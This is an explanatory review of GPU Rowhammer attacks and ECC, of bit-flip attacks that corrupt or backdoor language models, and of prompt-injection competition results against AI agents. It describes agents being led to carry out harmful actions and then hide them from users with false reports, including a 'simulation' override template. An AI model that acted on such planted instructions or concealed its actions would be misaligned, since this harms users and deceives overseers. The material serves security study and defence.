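All the attacks up to this point relied on ECC being off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Turning ECC on stopped the attacks, and NVIDIA recommended that customers do so after GPUHammer, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

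ECC worked because the flips were so sparse. It repairs one flip in each protected block, which is only 16 bytes long on these cards, so an attacker needs at least two flips in the same block. If n flips fall at random among N blocks, about n²/2N blocks are expected to contain two flips. Four banks of an A6000 contain about 33.6 million blocks, so the 379 flips from GDDRHammer would produce about 379² / (2 × 33.6 million) = 0.002 such blocks. An attacker would therefore be very unlikely to find one.

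The number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so an attack that produces 150 times as many flips should produce more than 20,000 times as many double flips. GPUThor, which the GPUHammer group published in August 2026, achieved an increase of about this size. Earlier attacks divided their activations evenly between the rows next to the target and decoys. Lin and colleagues studied how the GPU merges memory requests and how its built-in defence behaves, then directed a much larger share of activations at the rows next to the target.

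They tested four workstation cards with ECC off, hammering four banks on each. The table compares the number of double flips they counted with the number expected if the flips were randomly distributed.

| Card | Flips in four banks | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips expected by chance | Double flips counted | Triple flips counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
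| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 266 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 49 | 53 | 0 |

The two sets of figures are close, so the large number of flips is enough to explain most of the double flips, and the attacker did not need to aim two flips at one block. Chance would produce an average of only about 0.5 triple flips on the A5000, but the experiment produced two. Weak cells may cluster slightly, although two events are too few to show this.

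Lin and colleagues counted the 387 double flips and two triple flips with ECC off, to see what ECC would have to deal with. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly reports them as results with ECC on. Lin and colleagues could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not offer the option. With ECC on, they recorded 94 errors that it detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption, in four banks of the A6000.

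The test also gave direct evidence that each 16 bytes on the A6000 has its own check byte. ECC sometimes repaired two flips within the same 32 bytes, which a single code covering all 32 could not have done.

The silent corruption began with three flipped bits, which ECC misidentified as a single flip in a fourth bit. ECC then flipped that bit too, recorded a successful correction and let the program continue with four wrong bits.

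The 94 detected errors were also useful to the attacker, because the GPU takes a moment to stop its programs after ECC detects a double flip. Until they stop, programs can still use the corrupted data, including a corrupted page table entry. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in positions that suited an attack on the page tables.

Lin and colleagues gained root privileges on the host with double flips only when the IOMMU was off, because the delay was too short for the more elaborate method from GPUBreach. The triple flip worked even with the IOMMU on, so their strongest result, root access despite both ECC and the IOMMU, depends on one triple flip found on one card. The paper demonstrates root access with ECC on only for the A6000, although The Next Web reports it for all four cards.

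ECC still makes the attack much slower. On an A6000 without ECC, the whole attack took about one minute. With ECC, the researchers spent about four days finding suitable flips without crashing the card, and then less than two minutes running the attack. They also assumed no other customer was using the card, which makes it easier to predict where data will be in memory. They did not show that the attack works with ECC on a busy cloud GPU.

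Crashing the card is much easier. With ECC on, hammering the A6000 caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one required a reset. If a cloud server takes 18 minutes to recover, as the researchers assume, continued hammering would keep it out of service for about five and a half hours a day. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported a fault that qualifies it for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy. An owner could abuse this to claim a new card.

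An error rate this high should be easy to notice, because without an attack, the A100s on the Delta supercomputer had only one such error every 283,000 GPU-hours.

### Which cards are affected

| Memory type | Cards on which researchers found flips | Cards on which GPUThor produced none |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000; RTX 3060 (GeForge) | A10, L4, L40, RTX 3080 laptop card, Ada-generation workstation cards |
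| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 | None | A30 |

Memory type alone does not determine whether a card is vulnerable. The A10 has GDDR6 memory and belongs to the same generation as the A6000, yet Lin and colleagues found no flips on it. They suggest that the A10's built-in defence may work differently. They tested one gigabyte of memory on each card in the right-hand column, using the attack patterns that had worked on the four vulnerable workstation cards.

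Memory may still be vulnerable even if an attack fails to flip any bits. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations on specialised equipment. HBM2 cells can therefore flip, and the A30's protection may come from its defences or from the way the GPU accesses its memory. A better attack could change the result, as happened with ECC.

The paper does not include any GDDR7 cards, although The Next Web reports that the researchers found no flips on that type. GDDR7 and HBM3, another recent type of memory, have additional error correction inside the chip. Lin and colleagues warn that several flips at once could still defeat this correction, as they have on DDR5 memory in ordinary computers.

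The Next Web cites a BleepingComputer report that attackers can still gain elevated privileges on the A100, a server GPU that many companies use for language models. The paper does not demonstrate this, because the researchers never tested an A100. They note that the A100 can confine a detected error to the program that encounters it, which limits crashes. But its ECC has the same basic limits as the A6000's, so a triple flip could still go undetected and allow an attack.

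This argument applies only if someone can produce triple flips in an A100, and the paper reports no flips on a card with HBM memory. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA also says the attack caused no flips in HBM2e, which some A100s use. The evidence so far does not show that the A100 is vulnerable to Rowhammer, but if a method of flipping its bits appears, an operator should not count on ECC alone.

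### Protection and its cost

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026, according to a summary by OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now together with an IOMMU that the administrator has checked is active. It also advises customers to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each GPU, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. The Next Web adds that NVIDIA advises restricting untrusted workloads. A driver update alone does not solve the problem.

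ECC repairs isolated flips and makes it harder for an attacker to find useful ones. The IOMMU blocks the simpler routes from the GPU to the host, but it doesn't protect data on the GPU, such as a model's weights. GPUBreach and the triple-flip attack also bypassed the IOMMU by exploiting the driver.

Monitoring can reveal an attack while the attacker is still searching for useful flips, because most flips are single-bit errors, which ECC corrects and counts. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections and then largely stops increasing, so a sudden rise is a more reliable warning than the total. ECC also counts a triple flip as an ordinary correction, so the log does not show any damage it did.

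ECC can slow a GDDR6 card by up to 10 per cent. On a 48-gigabyte card, it also takes up 3 gigabytes that could otherwise hold weights or the KV cache.

Keeping untrusted programs off the GPU is the most effective measure, because every attack described here requires the right to run code on it. It can also be the most expensive measure. Cloud providers save money by letting several customers share a GPU, and The Next Web expects prices to rise if each customer needs a separate one.

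Some ways of sharing a GPU may be safer than others. Lin and colleagues say that GPUBreach can work whether programs take turns on a card or run side by side, but not in some virtual GPU setups that disable a memory feature it needs. They list the outcome as unknown for cards split into separate hardware partitions.

A GPU with only one user also needs protection if that user runs code they did not write. A package downloaded for a training job, or a program written by an AI agent, may have the same access to the GPU as a malicious customer would on a shared one. With a single user, the main danger is that such a program gains control of the host.

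Lin and colleagues believe that a complete fix requires new hardware. They recommend error correction that can handle more flips, although this would use more memory and bandwidth. They also recommend defences that count each row's activations or give the memory extra time to refresh rows under attack, but an operator can't add either to an existing card.

Software changes could still limit the damage. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues propose that NVIDIA's driver check all values it receives from the GPU and keep page tables away from ordinary data. The first change would close the route they used to reach the host while the IOMMU was on, and the second would make page tables much harder to corrupt. Neither would stop an attacker from flipping bits directly in another customer's model.

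Code for the weaker attacks, including GDDRHammer and GPUBreach, is already public. The GPUThor code was not yet due in early October; The Next Web gives its release date as 15 November 2026. Neither the GPUThor paper nor OSG's notice reports an attack outside a laboratory. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a card with ECC off keeps no record of flipped bits and its owner would see only the consequences.

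## How few flipped bits are enough to change a language model's behaviour?

In simulations, one well-chosen flip can make a language model with 14 billion weights fail every question in a test. Subtler changes, such as a false answer to one chosen question or a bias toward one brand, took between one and 50 flips. Random flips do far less harm. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a single random flip lowered average accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. Targeted flips do more harm because the attacker first searches for the right bits, and nearly all the published results assume that the attacker can then flip whichever bits the search selects.

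### How a targeted search works

Trying every bit would take an attacker too long. In *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025), testing one flip on 100 questions took about eight seconds in Qwen3-14B, a model with 14.8 billion weights. At that speed, one GPU would need about 59,000 years to test all 237 billion bits. The search therefore uses a quick estimate for the weights to choose the best candidates, and tests only those.

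The attacker first turns the aim into a loss, a number that measures how unlikely the model finds a given text. To destroy accuracy, the attacker looks for flips that raise the loss on correct answers. To plant a particular false answer, the attacker looks for flips that lower the loss on that answer. A standard calculation, which developers also use in training, then gives a gradient for every weight. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if the weight moved slightly, so a first-order estimate of a flip's effect is

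change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight

If the BF16 weight of 0.0156 from the earlier example has a gradient of −4, flipping its sign bit changes the weight by −0.031, which should raise the loss by about 0.125. Flipping the top mantissa bit changes the weight by 0.0078, which should lower the loss by 0.031. Flipping the top exponent bit raises the weight to 5.3 × 10^36. The formula then predicts that the loss will fall by 2 × 10^37, which is impossible because this kind of loss can't go below zero.

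The estimate fails because a gradient describes the loss only near the weight's current value. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, write out the terms that it omits:

change in loss = gradient × change + ½ × curvature × change² + higher-order terms

The curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. If it is 10 in the example, the second term adds only 0.005 for the sign flip but about 10^74 for the top exponent bit. The latter is far larger than the first term, and the higher-order terms may be larger still. In practice, a weight this large tends to produce infinity or "not a number" in later calculations. *TFL*, from the same team as SBFA, tried a plain gradient search on three BF16 models, and on each of them the first flip caused an error that ended the attack.

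Guo and colleagues avoid this by considering only flips that keep a weight within its layer's existing range. In their example, an FP16 weight of 0.5 is in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1. Flipping the top exponent bit would produce 32,768, so they exclude it. Flipping the sign bit would produce −0.5, a change of 1, which is the largest allowed for this weight. They score each weight by multiplying its largest allowed change by the size of its gradient. Then they test the 100 highest-scoring candidates one at a time and keep the most damaging flip. The search took 18 minutes for Qwen3-14B on one A100, and most of that time went to testing the candidates.

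The tests are necessary because even a permitted flip can be too large for the estimate to be accurate. Adding the estimates for several flips is also inaccurate, since each flip changes the gradients of the other weights. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama model collapsed after 20 flips chosen in two rounds of ten, but not after 20 or even 50 flips chosen in a single round.

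Rakin, He and Fan introduced the bit-flip attack in 2019 to ruin image classifiers. According to Guo and colleagues, early studies showed that as few as three flips could drastically lower a classifier's accuracy. Language models have hundreds of times as many weights as ResNet-50, a common classifier with 25 million, and researchers at first assumed that their size made them harder to break.

### Destroying accuracy

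In *GenBFA* (2024), Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues flipped three bits in Llama-3-8B. Xu and colleagues report that this cut the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 67 per cent to zero. The model produced gibberish, and its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 12.6 to about 470,000. A perplexity of 12.6 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so after the attack its predictions were worse than random guesses.

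Guo and colleagues flipped a single bit in each of seven BF16 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which had 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Before the attack, the models answered between 53 and 77 per cent of MMLU questions correctly. Afterwards, they answered none correctly. These are the best results from three runs with 100 questions each, but the effect is too large for luck to explain. Random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so a score of zero suggests that the models no longer gave usable answers.

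The damage extended to tasks not used in the search. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, flips chosen with MMLU questions also reduced accuracy to zero on SST-2, a test of judging whether film reviews are positive, and on the GSM8K mathematics problems. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, accuracy fell from 79 to 32 per cent for Llama and from 83 to 41 per cent for Qwen.

Guo and colleagues call their flips "sneaky" because the changed weight has a normal size for its layer. A check for extreme weights would miss this weight, but users would notice the broken answers, so the attack is more like an outage than a subtle manipulation.

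Depending on the model, between 8 and 53 different single-bit flips could each push MMLU accuracy below guessing. In Llama-3.1-8B, many of these flips were in the compressing step of an early layer. Huang and colleagues had found the same kind of step to be the most vulnerable to random faults in the final block. When Guo and colleagues excluded the early-layer step from their search, they still found 18 critical flips, most of them in the same step of the neighbouring layer.

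Storing weights as 8-bit integers makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. When the researchers attacked only the integer weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three took three to seven. The software they used to convert the models keeps a small share of the weights in a 16-bit format, and when the attack included those weights, one flip was enough in every test.

The choice of bit matters as much as the choice of weight. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier attack by Almalky and colleagues (2025) that flipped only sign bits. Qwen-1.8B still scored 94 per cent on SST-2 after 500 of those flips, but a single flip found by Guo and colleagues' newer search reduced its score to zero.

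### Wrong answers in readable text

Gibberish reveals an attack, so Xu and colleagues looked for flips that make answers wrong but leave them readable. Their loss function rewards flips that make important words in the correct answer less likely, such as "Everest" in an answer about the tallest mountain, and penalises flips that raise the perplexity. Without the penalty, the text became incoherent, and without the reward, accuracy hardly changed.

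The tests covered five models with 3 to 32 billion weights, using 50 flips for 8-bit versions and 100 for 4-bit versions. In the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 65.7 to 7.6 per cent on GSM8K and from 74.8 to 12.6 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. But the GSM8K answers sounded almost as natural as before. GPT-4o rated their naturalness at 66.0 before the attack and 63.0 after it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

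These ratings overstate how convincing the text was, because Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to be lenient and to ignore whether the content made sense. Under their instructions, a sentence with clear grammatical errors or even no meaning can score 60 to 80. Other results show a larger decline, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's on TriviaQA, where the rating fell from 90.4 to 52.2 and perplexity rose from 28 to 114.

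The sample answers also vary in how believable they are. The attacked Llama model named Mauna Kea in Hawaii as the tallest mountain, which a reader could easily believe. When asked for the boiling point of water, it replied that it was looking for a simple answer and hoping for something like 0.7C. This reply is readable, but anyone who saw it would suspect a fault. The attack clearly avoids gibberish, but the evidence that it would fool an attentive user is weaker.

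### Changing the answers to chosen questions

A model that gets nearly everything wrong will soon attract attention, so the researchers in *TFL* tried to change its answers to just two questions, about the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world, and leave everything else alone. The search rewarded flips that made a chosen false answer more likely and penalised those that reduced performance on unrelated material.

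Three models with 8 to 14 billion weights gave both false answers after 3 to 14 flips. In Qwen3-8B, the researchers needed one flip to replace George Washington with William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, and eight to replace Washington with "Sakiko", a Japanese given name. They needed 32 flips to make the model answer both questions with unrelated names.

The model's scores for the next token explain the difference. Where Llama-3.1-8B would have written "George", that token scored 26.4 and "John" was among the next highest at 17.4, so the attack had to overcome a gap of 9 points. The first token of "Sakiko" scored only 10.25, which left a gap of about 16 points. A plausible falsehood is therefore easier to plant than an absurd one, and readers are also less likely to question it.

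The side effects are harder to judge because the tables give accuracy only after the attack. The attacked 8-bit models scored 36 to 52 per cent on TriviaQA, while Xu and colleagues measured 71 to 75 per cent for unattacked 8-bit versions of the same three models. The two studies may have run the test differently, so this comparison can't prove that the flips damaged the models' general knowledge. But it casts doubt on the claim that unrelated tasks suffered little or no loss. The scores for reading comprehension and mathematics were mostly close to or above those that Xu and colleagues measured, which supports the claim for those tasks.

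An attack that uses fewer flips is not always harder to notice. The main experiments changed only the output layer. When the researchers extended the search to all of Llama-3.1-8B, the number of flips fell from 13 to 4, but the model then failed every mathematics problem.

### Steering opinions and agents

Some attacks change a model's general behaviour rather than its answer to a particular question. In *PrisonBreak* (2024), Coalson, Woo and colleagues removed models' refusals by flipping at most 25 bits.

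Yan and colleagues tried to shift a model's opinion on a topic, an attack they call "decision-level hijacking". In one scenario, they tried to make the model praise Coca-Cola and disparage Pepsi. In the other, they tried to make it more sceptical about climate change. Twelve bit flips in Llama-3.2-3B were enough to produce the bias towards Coca-Cola. Before the attack, the model said the two drinks had similar sugar content. Afterwards, it said Coca-Cola tasted sweeter and better and Pepsi was bland.

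The researchers counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the sentiment of the answer shifted by more than a set amount. Attacks succeeded on 59.0 to 84.6 per cent of prompts across three models and both topics. Without any attack, the sentiment shifted that much on 9.0 to 15.4 per cent of prompts, probably because the models' answers vary from run to run. Twelve random flips raised this figure only slightly, from 12.5 to 19.3 per cent in one comparison.

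An automatic classifier measured the sentiment, and the paper describes only one classifier for each topic. The search apparently optimised the same score that the researchers used to judge the result, which could exaggerate the effect. The sample answers about Coca-Cola are still plainly biased. Those about climate change are milder. The attacked model describes climate action as often costly and uncertain in its outcome, but does not deny that the climate is changing.

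Yan and colleagues checked for side effects only on Llama-3.2-3B in the Coca-Cola scenario. Perplexity rose by 0.06 per cent and MMLU accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not reveal the attack. Opinions of 14 other brands moved by an average of 0.021 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for the two target brands.

*Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Flip-Agent, an attack on models that act as agents. After up to 50 flips in an 8-bit model, a shopping agent is meant to recommend the attacker's preferred brand when it encounters a trigger, an ordinary word such as "sneakers" that an innocent user might type. Without the trigger, the agent is meant to behave as before.

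When the trigger was in the user's request, the attack succeeded in 92.6 to 99.2 per cent of cases across six models. Without a trigger, the agents gave the same final output as the unaltered versions for 90 to 100 per cent of requests. The attack was less reliable when the trigger appeared only in material from an earlier step, such as a list of products, succeeding in 22.2 to 94.4 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the length of that material, which made the trigger less prominent. For one model, the material could be more than seven times as long as the user's request.

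They also changed which tool an agent used, for example by making it search one online shop instead of another. This succeeded in 67.3 to 100 per cent of cases, while the final output stayed the same in at least 90 per cent. A user who checks only the recommendation would not see that the agent had sent the search to a different company.

| Attack | Models | Flips | Effect on the target | Effect on other tasks |
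|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBFA | Llama-3-8B | 3 | MMLU accuracy from 67 per cent to zero | Gibberish |
| SBFA, by Guo and colleagues | Seven BF16 models, 1.7 to 14 billion weights | 1 | MMLU accuracy to zero | Zero on two other tests and large losses on a third, for the two models checked |
| SilentStriker, by Xu and colleagues | Five, 3 to 32 billion weights | 50 or 100 | Accuracy of 12.6 per cent or less on three tests | General loss of accuracy is the aim |
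| *TFL* | Three, 8 to 14 billion weights | 3 to 14 | Chosen false answers to two questions | Uncertain; TriviaQA scores look low |
| Decision hijacking, by Yan and colleagues | Three, 3 to 14 billion weights | 12 in Llama-3.2-3B | Opinion shifted on 59.0 to 84.6 per cent of prompts | Very small in the one model checked |
| Flip-Agent, by Wang and colleagues | Eight, 3 to 13 billion weights | Up to 50 | Chosen brand or tool in 22.2 to 100 per cent of cases | Same final output in 75 to 100 per cent of cases |

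### What the attacker must know

All of these searches need the model's exact weights, because an attacker can't calculate gradients without them. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Llama or Qwen. Yan and colleagues argue that an attacker could identify which open model a service uses by asking it a few questions, and then run the search on their own computer. A company that keeps its weights secret does not face this attack unless someone steals them. GPUBreach can copy weights from a running model, but by then the attacker already controls the GPU's memory.

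The attacker also needs to know how the service stores the model. The same weight has different bits in BF16 and in an 8-bit format, so a flip chosen for one version is meaningless for the other. If the operator has trained the model further on private data, its weights will differ from the public ones. A flip that destroys the public model might still work on the altered one, but in the experiments described here, the flips were found and tested on the same version. An attack on an agent requires still more information, and Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the agent's whole workflow as well as its weights.

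Finally, the attacker has to find the chosen weight in physical memory. Knowing its position in the model file is not enough, because the operating system or GPU driver decides where each part of the file goes. The location can also change. Xu and colleagues point out that some systems move parts of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, in and out of memory as needed. They did not test their attack on such a model.

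### From simulated to physical flips

Guo et al., Xu et al., Yan et al. and Wang et al. all flipped the bits in software, so their results show what a flip would do but not whether an attacker could cause it. With Rowhammer, the chosen bit has to be stored in a weak memory cell. Each such cell usually flips in only one direction, so the bit must also hold the right value beforehand.

*TFL* reports Rowhammer tests on real hardware as well as simulations. The tests used a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of DDR3 memory and a separate DDR4 module. They found 5.5 million weak cells in the desktop's memory, about half of which flipped from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0. But the paper reports no separate results for a model attacked in this way. Even an 8-bit version of its smallest models would need about 8 gigabytes for the weights, so the desktop could hardly have run one entirely from its memory.

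On that desktop, it is fairly realistic to assume that an attacker can reach any chosen bit. Operating systems usually divide memory into pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. If the weak cells are spread evenly, then for any given position in a page, about 84 pages have a cell there that flips in the required direction. An attacker who could get the model's data placed in one of those pages could flip the chosen bit.

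Researchers have managed far fewer bit flips on GPUs. Coalson and colleagues obtained ten physical flips on an A6000, two of them on the top exponent bit. With so few weak cells, an attacker has to look for something harmful to do with the available flips, rather than choose the best bit and expect to flip it. That is much easier if the aim is to ruin a model than if 12 or 50 particular bits must change together.

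GPUThor has since narrowed this gap. It produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with ECC off, compared with about 690,000 on the DDR3 desktop. If the rest of the card's 48 gigabytes is similar, the card has about 5.5 million weak cells, as many as the desktop. However, GPU drivers often use 2-megabyte pages, each with 16.8 million bit positions. Only about a third of those positions would have a weak cell in any of the card's pages, and fewer would have one that flips in the direction the attacker needs.

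An attacker would be unable to flip most chosen bits, so the attack's feasibility depends largely on how many other bits would work, and there seem to be plenty. Each model in SBFA had 8 to 53 bits that could ruin it with a single flip. Wang and colleagues found that their attack still had a success rate above 90 per cent when the 100 most important bits were protected. A collapse caused by one flip therefore looks feasible on a vulnerable GPU without ECC. An attack that needs dozens of flips would be harder, because the attacker must find a suitable memory cell for each one and place all the affected parts of the model correctly. None of the work described here demonstrates either kind of attack on a language model in GPU memory.

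Error-correcting code (ECC) memory makes these attacks much harder. Yan and colleagues write that ECC has difficulty with multi-bit flips, but this applies only to flips within the same protected block. If their 12 flips fall in 12 different blocks, ECC repairs all of them. To change even one weight unnoticed, an attacker would generally need three flips in one block, as in the one triple flip that got past ECC in the GPUThor test.

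An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables, as in GPUBreach, can change 50 weights as easily as one, so the shortage of weak cells matters much less to them.

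## How often does prompt injection succeed against current AI agents?

About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded in a public prompt injection competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, held in late 2025. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. Prompt injection is easier to test on working models than bit-flip attacks are, because a tester only has to give the model text and watch what it does. Most published bit-flip attacks on language models are simulations.

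Some newer models resist similar attacks better. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a single attempt using attacks from a later round of the competition succeeded against its Claude Opus 5 only 0.2 per cent of the time. In a different test, where the model worked in a web browser, the figure was 3.7 per cent. The rate depends heavily on the task, the attacker and what the testers count as success.

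### How the competition worked

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published results from 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, health care and home automation. In 15 it worked on software, and in eight it operated a computer by reading screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began partway through an ordinary task, when the agent was about to read something an outsider could have written. Participants wrote that text, and the agent then continued the task and gave its final answer.

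The harmful action was always related to the task, so it did not stand out. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. Another customer's review contains a planted instruction for the assistant to post a one-star review instead and report that it has posted the five-star one.

The competition had 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. Participants saw random aliases instead of model names, so they could not easily single out one company's model. They could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The published success rates are the number of successes divided by all attempts, submitted or not.

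Two automatic checks determined whether a submission succeeded. A program compared the agent's tool calls, commands or clicks with the action the attacker was supposed to cause. A language model then read the conversation, with the planted text removed, and scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One criterion was that the answer gave no hint of the injection. Some scenarios also required a false explanation, such as describing a destructive command as routine maintenance.

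In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass a check on the action and a check on the answer. Seven scenarios checked only the action, and two checked only the answer. The organisers set the pass mark for answers at 7, based on earlier competitions, and did not test other values on the new data.

Attacks counted as successful only if the agent's answer also hid them from the user, which lowered the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its answer hid the attack in about 53 per cent of those cases, for an overall rate of 8.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5's answer hid the attack in only 23.7 per cent of the cases where it carried out the harmful action, so its overall rate of 0.5 per cent implies that it did so in about 2 per cent of attempts. The higher figures, 16 and 2 per cent, are more relevant to an operator who would be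 harmed whether or not the user noticed.

### Differences between models and tasks

Prompt injection attacks against Anthropic's three models had success rates of 0.5 per cent (Opus 4.5), 1.0 per cent (Sonnet 4.5) and 1.3 per cent (Haiku 4.5). Rates were also low for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The rate was 4.8 per cent for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent.

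Opus 4.5, the strongest model, looks less secure when judged by the number of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. Participants beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The organisers excluded four scenarios from a pilot round from these results. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were still finding new successful attacks when the competition ended.

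Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8 per cent of attempts on agents using tools, 3.1 per cent on agents operating a computer and 2.5 per cent on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real coding sessions and may have resembled the models' safety training. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to this order, with a rate of 16.2 per cent when it operated a computer and 8.9 per cent when it used tools.

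More capable models were not reliably safer. The researchers compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success and, with 13 models, could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

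Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods affect resistance to prompt injection more than a model's capability does. Attack success rates were similar within the Claude and GPT families, which supports this conclusion, although the more capable Claude models resisted attacks better than the less capable ones.

### Attacks that work on several models

The organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all 13 models and two others to test whether an attack written for one model also works on others. The attacks succeeded 53 per cent of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and 2.5 per cent of the time on Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because each of these attacks had already worked at least once.

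Attacks that had succeeded against a resistant model were the most widely effective. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit a shared weakness in how these models follow instructions. The choice of scenarios may also have contributed, because the attacks on Opus 4.5 came from the minority of scenarios in which any attack on it succeeded, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on any model.

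One attack template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes in wording. It told the agent that it was in a simulation and presented the planted instructions as the simulation's controls. A single participant produced all 63 successful attacks that used this template. One person can therefore find an attack that works across many scenarios and models even when the average success rate is low.

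### Conditions that raised or lowered the rates

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted text, because participants saw the conversation in advance and knew the target action. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any filters that screen a model's input or output, so the results apply to models without that protection.

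Other rules made the attackers' task harder. Besides having to hide most attacks, participants got only one turn and could not follow up after the agent responded. Additional turns can make a large difference in related attacks. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, which tests AI systems, raised its jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 from 4.3 to 78.5 per cent by spreading the attack over several turns.

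Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 were the only models of the 13 that ran with reasoning, the step in which a model writes out its thoughts before answering. One of these three had the highest attack success rate. When the organisers reran the successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30 per cent worked with reasoning and 35 per cent without it, a modest benefit measured in only one model.

The results also depend heavily on what a small group tried, because about 50 participants accounted for 88 per cent of the activity. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, and attacks did not succeed noticeably more often against models with more attackers. The ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

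### Newer models in developers' own tests

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of Gray Swan's competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In an earlier competition in spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4 per cent. That is close to the later competition's average of 3.2 per cent, but the models, tasks and rules were different, so the two figures do not show whether agents became safer in between.

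Anthropic used attacks from the first-quarter round to test its own models and its competitors'. The set contained 1,130 attacks in 28 new scenarios, according to the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The attacks were meant to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data, deleting files or making unwanted payments. Gray Swan collected the attacks, but Anthropic ran the tests, so the results are Anthropic's own figures.

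An attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0 per cent chance of a successful prompt injection against Opus 5. The chance was 5.5 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4 and 43.9 per cent for two other versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards. It tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards, so safeguards don't explain Claude's lead.

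The attack set could still favour some models. How hard the attacks are for a given model depends partly on which models participants were targeting when they wrote them. After the first competition, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. If they did the same after later rounds, developers could have trained their models to resist attacks much like those in the test. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

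Anthropic therefore also tested its models with attackers that adjust their methods. For coding and computer use, Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each scenario. For browser use, Anthropic used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The table shows the results with reasoning on and without additional safeguards.

| Model | Arena attacks: success within 15 attempts | Coding: success per attempt | Computer use: success per attempt | Browser: success per attempt |
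|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

The models rank differently from test to test. Sonnet 5 was the least resistant of the four to the arena attacks but the most resistant in coding and browser use. Mythos 5 did well everywhere except in the browser, where almost a third of attempts succeeded. A model's good result on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

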